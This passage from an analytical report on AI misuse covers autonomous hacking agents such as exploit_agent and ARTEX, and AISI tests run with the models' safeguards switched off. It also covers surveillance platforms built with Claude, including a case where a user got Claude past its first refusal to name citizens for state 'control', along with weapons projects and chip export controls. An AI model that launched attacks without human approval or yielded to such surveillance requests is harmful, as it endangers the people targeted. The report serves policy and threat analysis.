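A person was involved at some stage in each of the campaigns above. After the Vapor Panda campaign became public, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. On 16 November the group reported that it had for the first time found attackers automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws without human involvement.

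Google found a system called exploit_agent on a server its owner had left exposed. When the makers of a popular web application release a security update, exploit_agent identifies the flaw the update fixes, writes an attack on it and runs the attack, all without human approval. Sites that have not yet installed the update are at risk. Notes in the files were in Russian, and one described the system as a pilot. The server also held stolen data, and records of victims suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

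NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* observes that Google gives no number of victims and does not establish that an attack written by exploit_agent produced the stolen data. Many machine-written attacks do not work. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed attacks on them appeared online, but none worked, according to Help Net Security. Nambiar's statement is also compatible with the November finding if he was referring to whole intrusions, since exploit_agent automates only the steps from a published fix to a launched attack.

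| Task or decision | GTG-1002 | Vapor Panda | exploit_agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | People | People | Not known |
| Finding a weakness | Agents | Agents, sometimes from material the operator supplied | Agents |
| Launching the attack | Agents, after a person approved | Agents, with a person stepping in at decision points | Agents, with no approval |
| Going deeper into the network | Agents, after a person approved the use of stolen credentials | Agents, with instructions from the operator | Scripts on the server, perhaps run by a person |
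| Deciding what to take | People | Not public | Not known |

Human involvement has fallen most in launching the attack. Operators with interchangeable targets can most easily leave the decision to launch to an AI agent, while a spy service with one chance at a particular ministry has more reason to keep a person in charge of it.

### A test on a hardened network

AISI's network tests give a better idea of what agents could do to a well-maintained system than real campaigns, which mostly show what they can do to badly maintained ones. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. AISI had hardened the network and not planted a way in, and both models did original security research to get through. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never took it over. The first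 model to beat AISI's small and weakly defended test network, Claude Mythos Preview, had done so only in April.

The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so the result applies to the developer itself, or to someone who has stolen the weights or found a way round the safeguards. A customer with an ordinary account would face more resistance. A set-up error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, which makes the test weaker evidence about breaking in from outside.

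The absence of active defenders on AISI's network may matter most. ARTEX makes no attempt to hide by default, and its rapid retries and abrupt jumps between stages stand out in a victim's logs. According to Help Net Security, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre says that agentic attack tools in general give up stealth for speed, but warns that later ones may not. Conspicuous activity did not hinder the models on AISI's network, but in a real company, someone reading the logs might have stopped the run in the first hour.

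### Surveillance with a smaller staff

A government that wants to watch its own population can often compel telephone companies to cooperate, so it doesn't need to break into anything. But it may lack the engineers to build a surveillance system and the analysts to read what it collects. Anthropic has found states using Claude in place of both.

In Mali, a single subscriber used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, an interception platform for the state intelligence service. Anthropic thinks the subscriber was an independent consultant in Bamako. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, flag people who use encryption and match individuals against the national biometric register. It also writes an intelligence dossier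 on any phone number an officer enters. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the subscriber had the warrant check removed from the part that writes the dossiers.

Claude built Lakana 360, but the platform runs on local models on the intelligence service's own premises. When Anthropic banned the consultant, it ended the engineering help but left the finished system working. If an operator needs a closed model only to build a system, the model's developer can intervene only during construction. Anthropic does not say how many people the service has tracked or arrested with the platform, but it notes that the American State Department and Human Rights Watch have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

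Mali's government could have bought an interception system from a commercial vendor, so the uplift was mainly lower cost and less dependence on a foreign supplier. Its access to the networks presumably came from state authority, which no model can provide.

According to Anthropic, a unit in China that gathers intelligence on religious groups has replaced its many teams of analysts with one office that uses Claude to produce thousands of investigations a month. Its subjects include Catholic cardinals across Asia, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist organisations and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Each dossier follows a template with a section on what the state could use as leverage over the person. Anthropic reports how many investigations the office produces, but not how accurate the dossiers were or what officials did with them.

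Accuracy may not matter much to a surveillance office. A wrong entry has no consequences for the analyst, though it may seriously harm the person named, so the operator can accept an error rate that would make an intrusion fail. Some users moved quickly from reading to choosing people to target. An Iranian unit analyzed 155,216 tweets and identified 39 opposition accounts to monitor. After Claude first refused, a user linked to China's police got it to name ten private citizens for "control", a category that included close monitoring and coercive questioning.

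One operator went further and tried to recruit informants. The operator, who knew no Arabic and worked in line with the priorities of Chinese state security, used Claude to search messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups for people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units there. The operator then spent several days approaching people in the local dialect, with Claude translating the replies as they arrived, and offered payment for reports on the units. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone accepted. A few years ago, the same attempt would have needed at least a linguist and probably a case officer who knew the region.

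### Faster, wider and more skilled

Much of the commentary on these cases conflates three claims: that agents make attackers faster, let them reach more victims, and make them more skilled. The evidence for the first is good. In one ARTEX case, an agent went from searching public code for secrets to taking stored data in five minutes. In the intrusions at African and Latin American educational institutions, the attackers waited two weeks before installing an agent, which then spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later, it needed less than an hour to spread to other machines and copy a database, as Help Net Security reports. Investigators chose to publish these striking cases, and typical ones may be slower. The two-week wait also shows that attackers can spend longer waiting out of caution than on all the technical work. A security team that reads its alerts the next morning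 is too late to stop attacks that move this quickly once they begin.

The evidence that agents reach more victims is nearly as good, provided that attempts are counted separately from successes. GTG-1002 had about 30 targets in 2025, and a single Vapor Panda controller had more than 200 a year later, or about 18 new ones a day. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* (2026) quotes CrowdStrike, which judges that ARTEX likely lets one operator use more techniques against more targets than manual work would allow. CrowdStrike also counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in part of October, though by then it was looking harder for them. Agents expand the number of targets even more in surveillance, because reading about one more person carries hardly any risk of discovery.

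The hardest claim to establish is that AI agents make attackers more skilled. Microsoft found that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques, and Anthropic says the same of the operations in its September report. But an attacker can use a familiar technique on a previously unknown flaw. GTG-10007's agents found several such flaws in a major security product, and the group confirmed them in its own laboratory. The French-speaking activist who used stolen keys had Claude develop an attack on an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress, and it worked on at least four sites. The activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and used the results to build a searchable database of political opponents.

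How much skill an operator gains from agents depends on how much it already had. An amateur can now do what used to require a competent professional. No public case yet shows agents getting into a network that a leading intelligence service's own experts could not have entered. AISI's December result suggests that the newest closed models could help even those experts, at least when nobody is defending the network. Until such a case appears, an analyst modelling a major state should assume that agents mainly increase the number of networks its experts can work on at once.

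## What the system can reach in the physical world: weapons, industry and laboratories

Physical attacks are harder to repeat than network intrusions, which an agent can retry within minutes for a few dollars. If a rocket misses, the operator has to build another. Physical work requires parts, materials, a test site and skilled manual workers. All of these cost money, and most involve suppliers or employees who may remember the customer.

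### Why physical work favours rich operators

A project that proceeds by trial and error can make only as many attempts as its money and time allow:

attempts = the smaller of (budget ÷ cost per attempt) and (time available ÷ time per attempt)

Suppose one test of a prototype costs $50,000 and takes three weeks, from ordering the parts to working out what went wrong. Real figures vary enormously, but these invented ones illustrate how operations in RAND's tiers would differ.

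| Tier | Budget | Time assumed | Tests the money allows | Tests the time allows at one site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC2 | $10,000 | 6 weeks | 0 | 2 |
| OC3 | $1 million | 6 months | 20 | 8 |
| OC4 | $10 million | 1 year | 200 | 17 |

The OC2 operator cannot afford a single test, and the OC3 crew runs out of time before money. The OC4 operation can get around the time limit by running five sites at once, which would allow 85 tests for about $4.3 million. The price of one test would pay for nearly 300 runs by GPT-6.2 Astra against AISI's hardest simulated network.

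Simulation reduces the number of physical tests an operator needs, and agents can write simulations quickly. But a simulation contains only what its builders knew to include, so someone eventually has to run a physical test.

Buying parts also leaves records with other people. Anthropic describes a group, GTG-27006, built around a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. He used Claude to look for goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Browser agents gathered prices for about 40 items per tender, and Claude drafted requests to suppliers in three languages. This replaced much of a purchasing clerk's work, but real companies still had to quote prices and ship the goods to somebody. Investigators can trace such purchases by connecting the records, but this is difficult because each request looks mundane by itself.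 Anthropic found this kind of activity particularly hard to identify for the same reason.

### Three weapons projects

Anthropic's September report was the company's first to cover the use of Claude for conventional weapons. Three of its six cases show how far different operators got.

| Group | Operator | Aim | Stage reached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-87001 | A cell in northern Yemen | A guided rocket and two longer-range missile programmes | Field test of the rocket | The test appears to have failed; no evidence of a weapon in service |
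| GTG-27005 | Probably a small freelance team in Russia | A swarm of attack drones able to select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision | Simulation, with code loaded onto real circuit boards | No flight or attack reported |
| GTG-17002 | A defence researcher in China | Software for planning how to suppress an opponent's air defences | Twelve versions of the software, the later ones with a default scenario of 12 targets in Taiwan | No operational use reported |

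The Yemeni cell used Claude in place of human software engineers. It ran several copies at once and gave each a role, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of the cell's requests. Within hours of the failed test, the cell asked Claude what had gone wrong.

That is a fast start on a diagnosis, but the cell would still have needed another rocket to test it. Anthropic reports no second launch, but it had a limited view of the programme, and the cell may have been further along in work it did without Claude. The cell, in northern Yemen, evidently had what a launch requires: a rocket, a site and people willing to take the physical risk.

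The Russian team is the best evidence that actors without great wealth can do physical work. Anthropic judges that the members were freelancers doing a mix of civilian and military jobs. They began the project in mid-May 2026, and by the time Anthropic banned their accounts, it could run on real hardware. Small drones and the boards that control them are cheap. But moving from a workbench demonstration to a swarm that works at the front would have required many drones, explosives and repeated trials against jamming. The members claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry and two state research funds. Anthropic could not verify this, but they would have needed that kind of backing to go further.

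The design also does not show that the drones could have chosen targets reliably. The team wanted them to distinguish enemies from friends, but Anthropic gives no error rate. An operator who cares little whom the drones kill might use them even if they were unreliable.

The Chinese project developed software, so it needed no workshop. The software ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, and assigned aircraft to suppress them over a campaign of several days. Anthropic links the researcher to institutions that include the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences. The software has no physical effect unless an air force flies the missions, but China already has one. AI help with software is therefore most useful to operators that already own the hardware, because software may be all they lack. Anthropic reports no test of the software against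 real defences, so it is unclear whether the plans were any good.

Across the weapons cases, Anthropic found that people used Claude on hardware they already understood and could obtain. Claude did the work of programmers, and in a separate Chinese project on torpedo defences it did the work of staff who write and review proposals. The operator of that project had Claude play a hostile expert and criticise successive drafts of a proposal more than 200 pages long. Nobody in these cases used Claude to replace a machinist, a test range or a supply of explosives.

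Software engineers are expensive and hard to recruit into a secret programme, so a programme that no longer needs them is cheaper and easier to staff. Models have improved steadily at simulated weapons engineering in Anthropic's tests. As the software gets cheaper, hardware will make up more of a weapon's cost, and investigators will learn more from watching purchases and test sites than from counting engineers.

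The bans came late in all three cases and, as with Mali's interception platform, could not disable what the operators had already built. The Yemeni cell had a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude. The Chinese researcher had connected the planning software to a second model, hosted on an internal network. The Russian drones were to carry their own small language model.

### Industry: using machinery the victim has paid for

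Physical effects are usually expensive to cause, and sabotage is the main exception. An attacker who takes over a factory's control system can use the pumps and furnaces already there instead of buying them, so the attack costs about as much as an ordinary intrusion.

Much of this machinery runs on programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that open valves, start motors and hold temperatures steady. In August 2026 five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that unnamed attackers were probing Siemens controllers, using scripts written with AI and disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) lists manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings as the sectors most often targeted. The agencies judged that the attackers were studying their targets and testing their tools so that they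 could cause disruption later. They also concluded that AI had greatly reduced the skill and time needed to write such tools.

The advisory lists equipment damage and safety incidents only as possible outcomes. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, likewise describes the activity as mostly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. Since then, nobody has publicly tied any damage to these scripts. Industrial sabotage did cause serious damage in 2026, but the most damaging cases have the weakest evidence that AI was used.

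| Incident | Physical effect | Evidence that the attackers used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Mexican water utility, January 2026 | None; the attempt to reach industrial systems failed | Strong: investigators recovered the AI-written tools |
| Minnesota water systems, July 2026 | Brief disruption in more than 30 communities | None made public |
| Probing of Siemens controllers, August 2026 advisory | None confirmed | Five agencies' assessment |
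| French refrigeration, October 2026 | About 700 shops hit; at least 15 small fires; tens of millions of euros in losses | Not established |

The Mexican case shows most clearly what a model contributed. *AI in the Breach*, by the American industrial security company Dragos, describes an unidentified intruder who had broken into the utility's office network and showed no knowledge of industrial equipment. While mapping the network, Claude found a server that linked the offices to the plant's control systems, recognised what it was and rated it a valuable target. Its attempts to get in failed, and Dragos found no sign that the intruder reached the plant by any other route. Dragos concludes that current models give attackers no new industrial abilities but make industrial systems easier to notice.

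Attackers disrupted the controls of community water systems in Minnesota over two days in late July. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* (2026), the city of Braham lost the use of its well and treatment plant until operators restored them. Utilities reported that the water stayed safe. The University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026) reports that utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents to the FBI. Some intelligence officials suspected Iran, but the federal government had not confirmed this by early August.

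The French attack was much more destructive. Montana Public Radio's *France accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reports that, according to the French government, Iranian military hackers took over refrigeration controllers and raised the temperature in the middle of the night. They also caused what the French cybersecurity agency called moderate effects at several small hydroelectric plants. El Español's *De la industria al supermercado* (2026) puts the losses at up to €220,000 for a single shop. If the total was €30 million, the average was about €43,000 per shop, and an operator could hardly have done that much physical damage as cheaply in any other way.

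AI may have helped with the European attacks, but the public evidence is circumstantial. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Recorded Future has tracked an Iranian group called GreenJuliett, or CyberAv3ngers, for about nine months. The group appears to have set up software that gives its members access to several AI models at once, and machines that probably belong to it have communicated with Claude's servers. Recorded Future thinks the group or an affiliate was probably behind the European attacks, but it has not independently linked the group's machines to those attacks or determined whether AI played any part.

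#### Whether agents supply the missing know-how

Attackers often find it easier to get into an industrial controller than to know what to do with it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) covers about forty attacks on industrial organisations, from a list compiled by the security company Kaspersky for the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached the machinery, and they differed from the rest in how well the attacker understood the equipment. In one of them, an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer. Engineers took most of a week to rebuild the system, partly because the replacement units did not match the originals.

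Only rich operators used to be able to buy this understanding, by hiring engineers from the industry. Agents may be bringing it within reach of poorer ones. Claroty, another industrial security company, told Sabin that it had used an agent to reproduce six months of manual research on a brand of refrigeration equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6 in tokens. Claroty could check the agent's answers against its earlier research, but an attacker would have to try them to find out whether they were right. General knowledge of a product also doesn't cover how a particular plant has wired and adjusted it. Those details matter more for a chemical works than for shop refrigerators, which are much alike.

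Agents will therefore probably help attackers most in sabotaging many small, similar, poorly protected sites, which takes only a modest budget. A large budget still matters for attacking a well-defended plant with unusual equipment, because the attacker may want to build a copy to practise on.

Plant owners are also connecting AI to machinery themselves. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. Respondents said that 26% of the AI systems they had in operation could send data or commands back to control systems, and they did not know whether another 26% could. An intruder who took over a system with this access would gain the plant's existing connection to its machinery. In the same survey, 39% of respondents had seen automated scanning and exploitation of exposed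 industrial devices, but scans can be automated without AI. A security chief at Nozomi Networks told Sabin that his company had also seen more probing but could not easily tell how much was AI-driven.

Geopolitics may have contributed more than AI to the year's rise in industrial hacking. Claroty's Sean Tufts thinks it did, and Iran was at war with the United States at the time. An analyst who attributes the whole rise to AI may wrongly expect it to continue after the fighting stops.

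### Laboratories and state-linked research

Biological work also divides into thinking and physical handling. A model can read papers, plan a study and analyse the results, but somebody has to keep the samples alive and carry out the procedures, often in a building with costly safety equipment. Much of the skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and find it hard to write down.

Anthropic found state-supported researchers who already had facilities and staff and also wanted to use its models. Its report describes five cases from countries where the company does not offer Claude, without naming the people, institutions or countries. One case involved the covert-access platform that came back within days of being banned. The platform served dozens of life scientists, some with ties to military institutions. In another case, a relay customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete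 grant application in about an hour. The application was for a state-associated laboratory that said it had high-containment facilities.

The help Claude gave varied with how much its safeguards interfered. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but blocks on the stronger models limited the work to the weakest ones. Anthropic judged that this researcher got mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. The safeguards barely interfered in two other cases, because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons and these researchers were studying new compounds with possible medical uses.

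None of this shows that anyone was making a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant harm. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, acknowledged that the company did not know whether one project at a military institute was meant for weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

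Scientists may not know that their work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed that their work was basic or defensive. An institute organised like that would send a model only plausible scientific questions. The developer would therefore have to look at who is asking and for which institution, and a relay hides that information.

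#### Automated and remote laboratories

Automated laboratories need fewer people because software-controlled robots move and measure the samples. A remote, or cloud, laboratory runs experiments for paying customers who send instructions over the internet. In February 2026, OpenAI and the American company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. The model designed each batch of experiments, the robots ran it, and the model used the results to design the next batch. After more than 36,000 experiments, the system had cut the cost of making a protein by 40%. People still prepared and loaded the materials.

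In an automated laboratory, an agent can choose experiments, have machines run them and use the results to choose the next ones. Running hundreds of attempts in parallel speeds up the slow part of physical work. An actor without a laboratory might use a remote one in place of its own trained staff, but the remote laboratory's staff can see what it orders, as can companies that make DNA to order and screen the requests. A state can avoid both kinds of scrutiny if it buys the robots and makes its own materials. Automation therefore helps most when an actor already has a laboratory. It also works best for repetitive procedures that are already reliable, and much new research is neither repetitive nor reliable.

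#### What a trial with novices can show

The best experiment on whether AI helps people in a real laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group used AI models from mid-2025 along with the internet, and the other used the internet alone. About 5% of the AI group completed a core set of tasks, compared with about 7% of the internet-only group. The difference was not significant.

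Those percentages represent four people and five people, so the trial could have missed a real effect on completion. Hong and colleagues' best estimate for a typical single task was that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, but the plausible range ran from 0.7, a reduction, to 2.6. The trial is good evidence that those models did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but it does not rule out a modest benefit to them.

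It says much less about a funded institute, because the institute fails at different things. Suppose that success takes both a sound plan and skilled hands:

chance of success = chance of a sound plan × chance of carrying it out

Suppose also that AI raises the chance of a sound plan from 40% to 80%. A novice who can carry out a plan 5% of the time goes from a 2% chance of success to 4%, a difference that a trial of this size would almost certainly not detect. An institute that can carry one out 90% of the time goes from 36% to 72%. The institute gains more from the same help because it is more likely to carry out the plan. These figures are invented, and an institute may well start with such good plans that AI adds little.

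An institute also has years instead of weeks, can repeat a failed step, and may care more about how soon it gets results than about whether it gets them at all. If writing and analysis take up 30% of a project and AI halves the time they need, the project takes 15% less time. A test of whether beginners can complete a procedure would not measure that time saving.

The models have also changed. Anthropic says its evaluations showed that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer give that assurance about its current models. To measure uplift for an institute, researchers would have to give current models to experienced scientists working on harmless projects of similar difficulty and compare their progress with that of colleagues without AI. Until someone does that, an analyst should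 treat the benefit to a well-equipped institute as unknown, rather than assume from the novices' result that it is zero.

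## Controls on computing power

An operator can copy a harness, a file of notes or an open-weight model for nothing, but it has to buy, rent or steal the chips that run them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that this makes computing power, or compute, an unusually good place to apply controls. Large installations are detectable because thousands of chips in one building use a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to supply them. Compute is quantifiable, so a law can set a numerical limit. The supply chain is also concentrated. Only a few companies design advanced chips, manufacture them or build the machines that print their circuits, so a government can influence the whole industry through them.

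Governments could use these properties to learn who is developing powerful AI, to steer chips towards some users and away from others, and to enforce rules. The paper's 19 contributors disagreed about which measures would be desirable. The paper recommends leaving small-scale computing alone, though it acknowledges that narrow models that need little compute could still be dangerous.

That exemption is a problem for analysts of misuse. By the earlier estimate, 19 chips could have done the planning for Vapor Panda's 200 intrusions in 11 days. They would fit in three eight-chip servers, which together draw about 30 kilowatts. That is as much as three or four home car chargers, and too little for anyone to find the servers by looking for unusual electricity use.

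### Export controls and smuggling

Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China and certain other countries. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption that licence applications would be denied with case-by-case review for some chips, including the H200 from Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 to China, as Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

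Smugglers often order servers for a supposed customer in a third country, then ship them to China. In one American case, prosecutors allege that smugglers used replica servers to fool inspectors, according to Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China*. The number of chips smuggled is unknown, but Diario TI also reports an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought capacity equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain the difference, though customs records also differ for innocent reasons.

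*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), written for the American research group C4ADS, documents much smaller transactions. Diario TI's summary lists 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total, and at least 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for $1.7 million.

The small transactions matter more for misuse than the large totals. If the universities' 56 chips were comparable to the H100, they would fill seven servers, each able to run V4 Flash. The chips cost about $30,000 each. At that price, the average diverted shipment, worth $268,000, would contain about nine chips, enough for one server. Export controls are therefore very unlikely to stop a well-resourced state from getting the few servers that a campaign needs, and an operator in a country outside the controls can buy them freely.

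Congress may soon tighten the rules. Eastland reports that on 3 December 2026 the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Another, the Match Act, would restrict the tools China needs to make its own chips. Neither was law on 5 December. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a separate bill that would reward whistleblowers with 10–30% of the fines collected from smugglers. It passed the Senate in May and went to the House. The rewards could help to expose even small shipments, because the people who pack and invoice them could report them.

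### Training thresholds

Some laws place extra duties on developers whose models are trained with more than a set amount of compute. Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect its weights. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires developers to publish safety information and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold and takes effect in January 2027.

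A training-compute threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the compute before training starts, long before anyone can test the finished model, and the figure is hard to dispute. More training compute has also tended to produce more capable models.

But these laws count computing power used for training, while an agent campaign uses it almost entirely for inference. The estimates in earlier sections also show a large difference between the amount these laws cover and the amount a campaign uses.

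| Activity | FLOP | EU threshold is larger by a factor of | California threshold is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of V4 Flash on a billion tokens | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 125,000 | 1.25 million |
| Planning 200 intrusions with V4 Flash | 7.3 × 10²¹ | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| Planning 200 intrusions with V4 Pro | 2.7 × 10²² | 370 | 3,700 |
| Training a V4 Pro-sized student on 151 million short answers | 4.4 × 10²² | 230 | 2,300 |
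| Training DeepSeek's V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 30 |

The last row assumes six operations per active parameter for each of DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens. A developer can therefore train a useful model for agents while staying below both thresholds.

Lawmakers could set a threshold for inference, but one low enough to cover Vapor Panda would also cover many ordinary businesses. Without caching, the group's planning would have cost about $62,000 at V4 Flash's off-peak price, which is an unremarkable annual bill for a software company. Training thresholds affect misuse less directly. They identify developers whose models an operator may later want to use or steal, and the EU's rules require those developers to protect the weights.

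### Customer checks by cloud providers

Operators can rent chips instead of buying them, so cloud providers might catch some that customs checks miss. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The department never finalized the proposal.

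Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had suggested a narrower scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Providers would verify customers' identities, keep records and report high-risk customers, but only above a certain amount of compute. Government and industry would set this threshold to capture the development of frontier models and adjust it as the technology changed. The threshold would exempt nearly all customers, including an operator who rented three servers. The Commerce Department's identity checks had no minimum, so they would have covered that operator, but they would also have required providers to collect personal details from vast numbers of harmless customers.

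#### The remote-access rule

The United States eventually regulated rented compute by controlling chip exports. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting time on them in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. An interim final rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that provides a large amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

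The rule defines a large amount as more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives the same figure.

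The exporter must find out how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese owners control any of them. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a restricted use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A data centre cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a shared pool of chips between buildings. It may also need a licence for chips it already has if it starts renting them to Chinese companies, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

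The details could still change, because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January. BIS maintains that its older rules already prohibited some of these rentals, but *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) considers that position contestable. The House has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department license remote access to the chips, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

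ChinaTalk points out several ways round the new rule. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts compute used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which videos to show, and BIS would have to verify that customers used the chips for nothing else. Enforcement is also uncertain because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule but the Commerce Department has to enforce it.

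Even perfect enforcement would leave room for an agent campaign. With 760 H100s, an operator could finish the planning for 200 intrusions in less than seven hours, or run 40 campaigns of Vapor Panda's size at the same time. An operator could also spread the work among unconnected providers, because agents attacking one ministry do not need a fast connection to agents attacking another. The rule also applies based on where a company is located, regardless of what it does, so it does not cover a European criminal group. If an operator hijacked a machine, the provider's records would show a legitimate customer.

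### Checking where a chip is

Location verification is meant to tell a regulator whether an exported chip is still where its owner says it is. A trusted server sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and returns it, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the chip's distance:

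greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a company has a licence to install a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia. A trusted server in nearby Singapore sends the chip a message and receives a reply 5 milliseconds later. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, and the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Even at light's speed in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the limit is 750 kilometres. The chip therefore can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore and from which a reply would take at least 38 milliseconds through fibre.

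Someone faking a chip's location can delay its reply but not speed it up, so the chip can't seem closer than it is. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, because network congestion or the chip's own processing could also have caused the delay. Regulators therefore need trusted servers fairly close to the places they want to check. They also have to trust that the chip's secret key hasn't been extracted, because a small computer in Johor with the key could answer while the chip worked in Shanghai.

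Nvidia has begun to use a version of this method. On 30 November 2026 it announced that smaller specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses signal delay and server data to assess whether chips are at an authorised site. It already covers more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections. Smugglers are unlikely to install the software voluntarily, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said what happens to customers who refuse.

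The Chip Security Act, the third chip bill cleared for the defence package, would make some form of checking compulsory. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that chipmakers would also have to share credible information about diverted chips. The version a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. If the bill becomes law this month, the department would have until December 2027. Eastland reports minimal changes to the bill, so the final text may differ slightly.

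Rehman, who has no legal training, identifies an important weakness in the committee's text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). The Commerce Department could accept periodic inspections in place of electronic checks. Owners who knew when inspectors were coming could hide the evidence, so Rehman argues for random or short-notice visits. The replica servers in the American prosecution suggest that inspectors have to check the hardware's identity even on a surprise visit.

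The larger limitation for misuse is that a chip's location does not show what it is computing. A licensed server in Johor could pass every location check while a customer used it to attack foreign ministries. Verification works against smuggled chips, but even then the regulator may learn only that a chip is missing, and the chip will keep working unless its hardware prevents it.

### Hardware that limits or reports workloads

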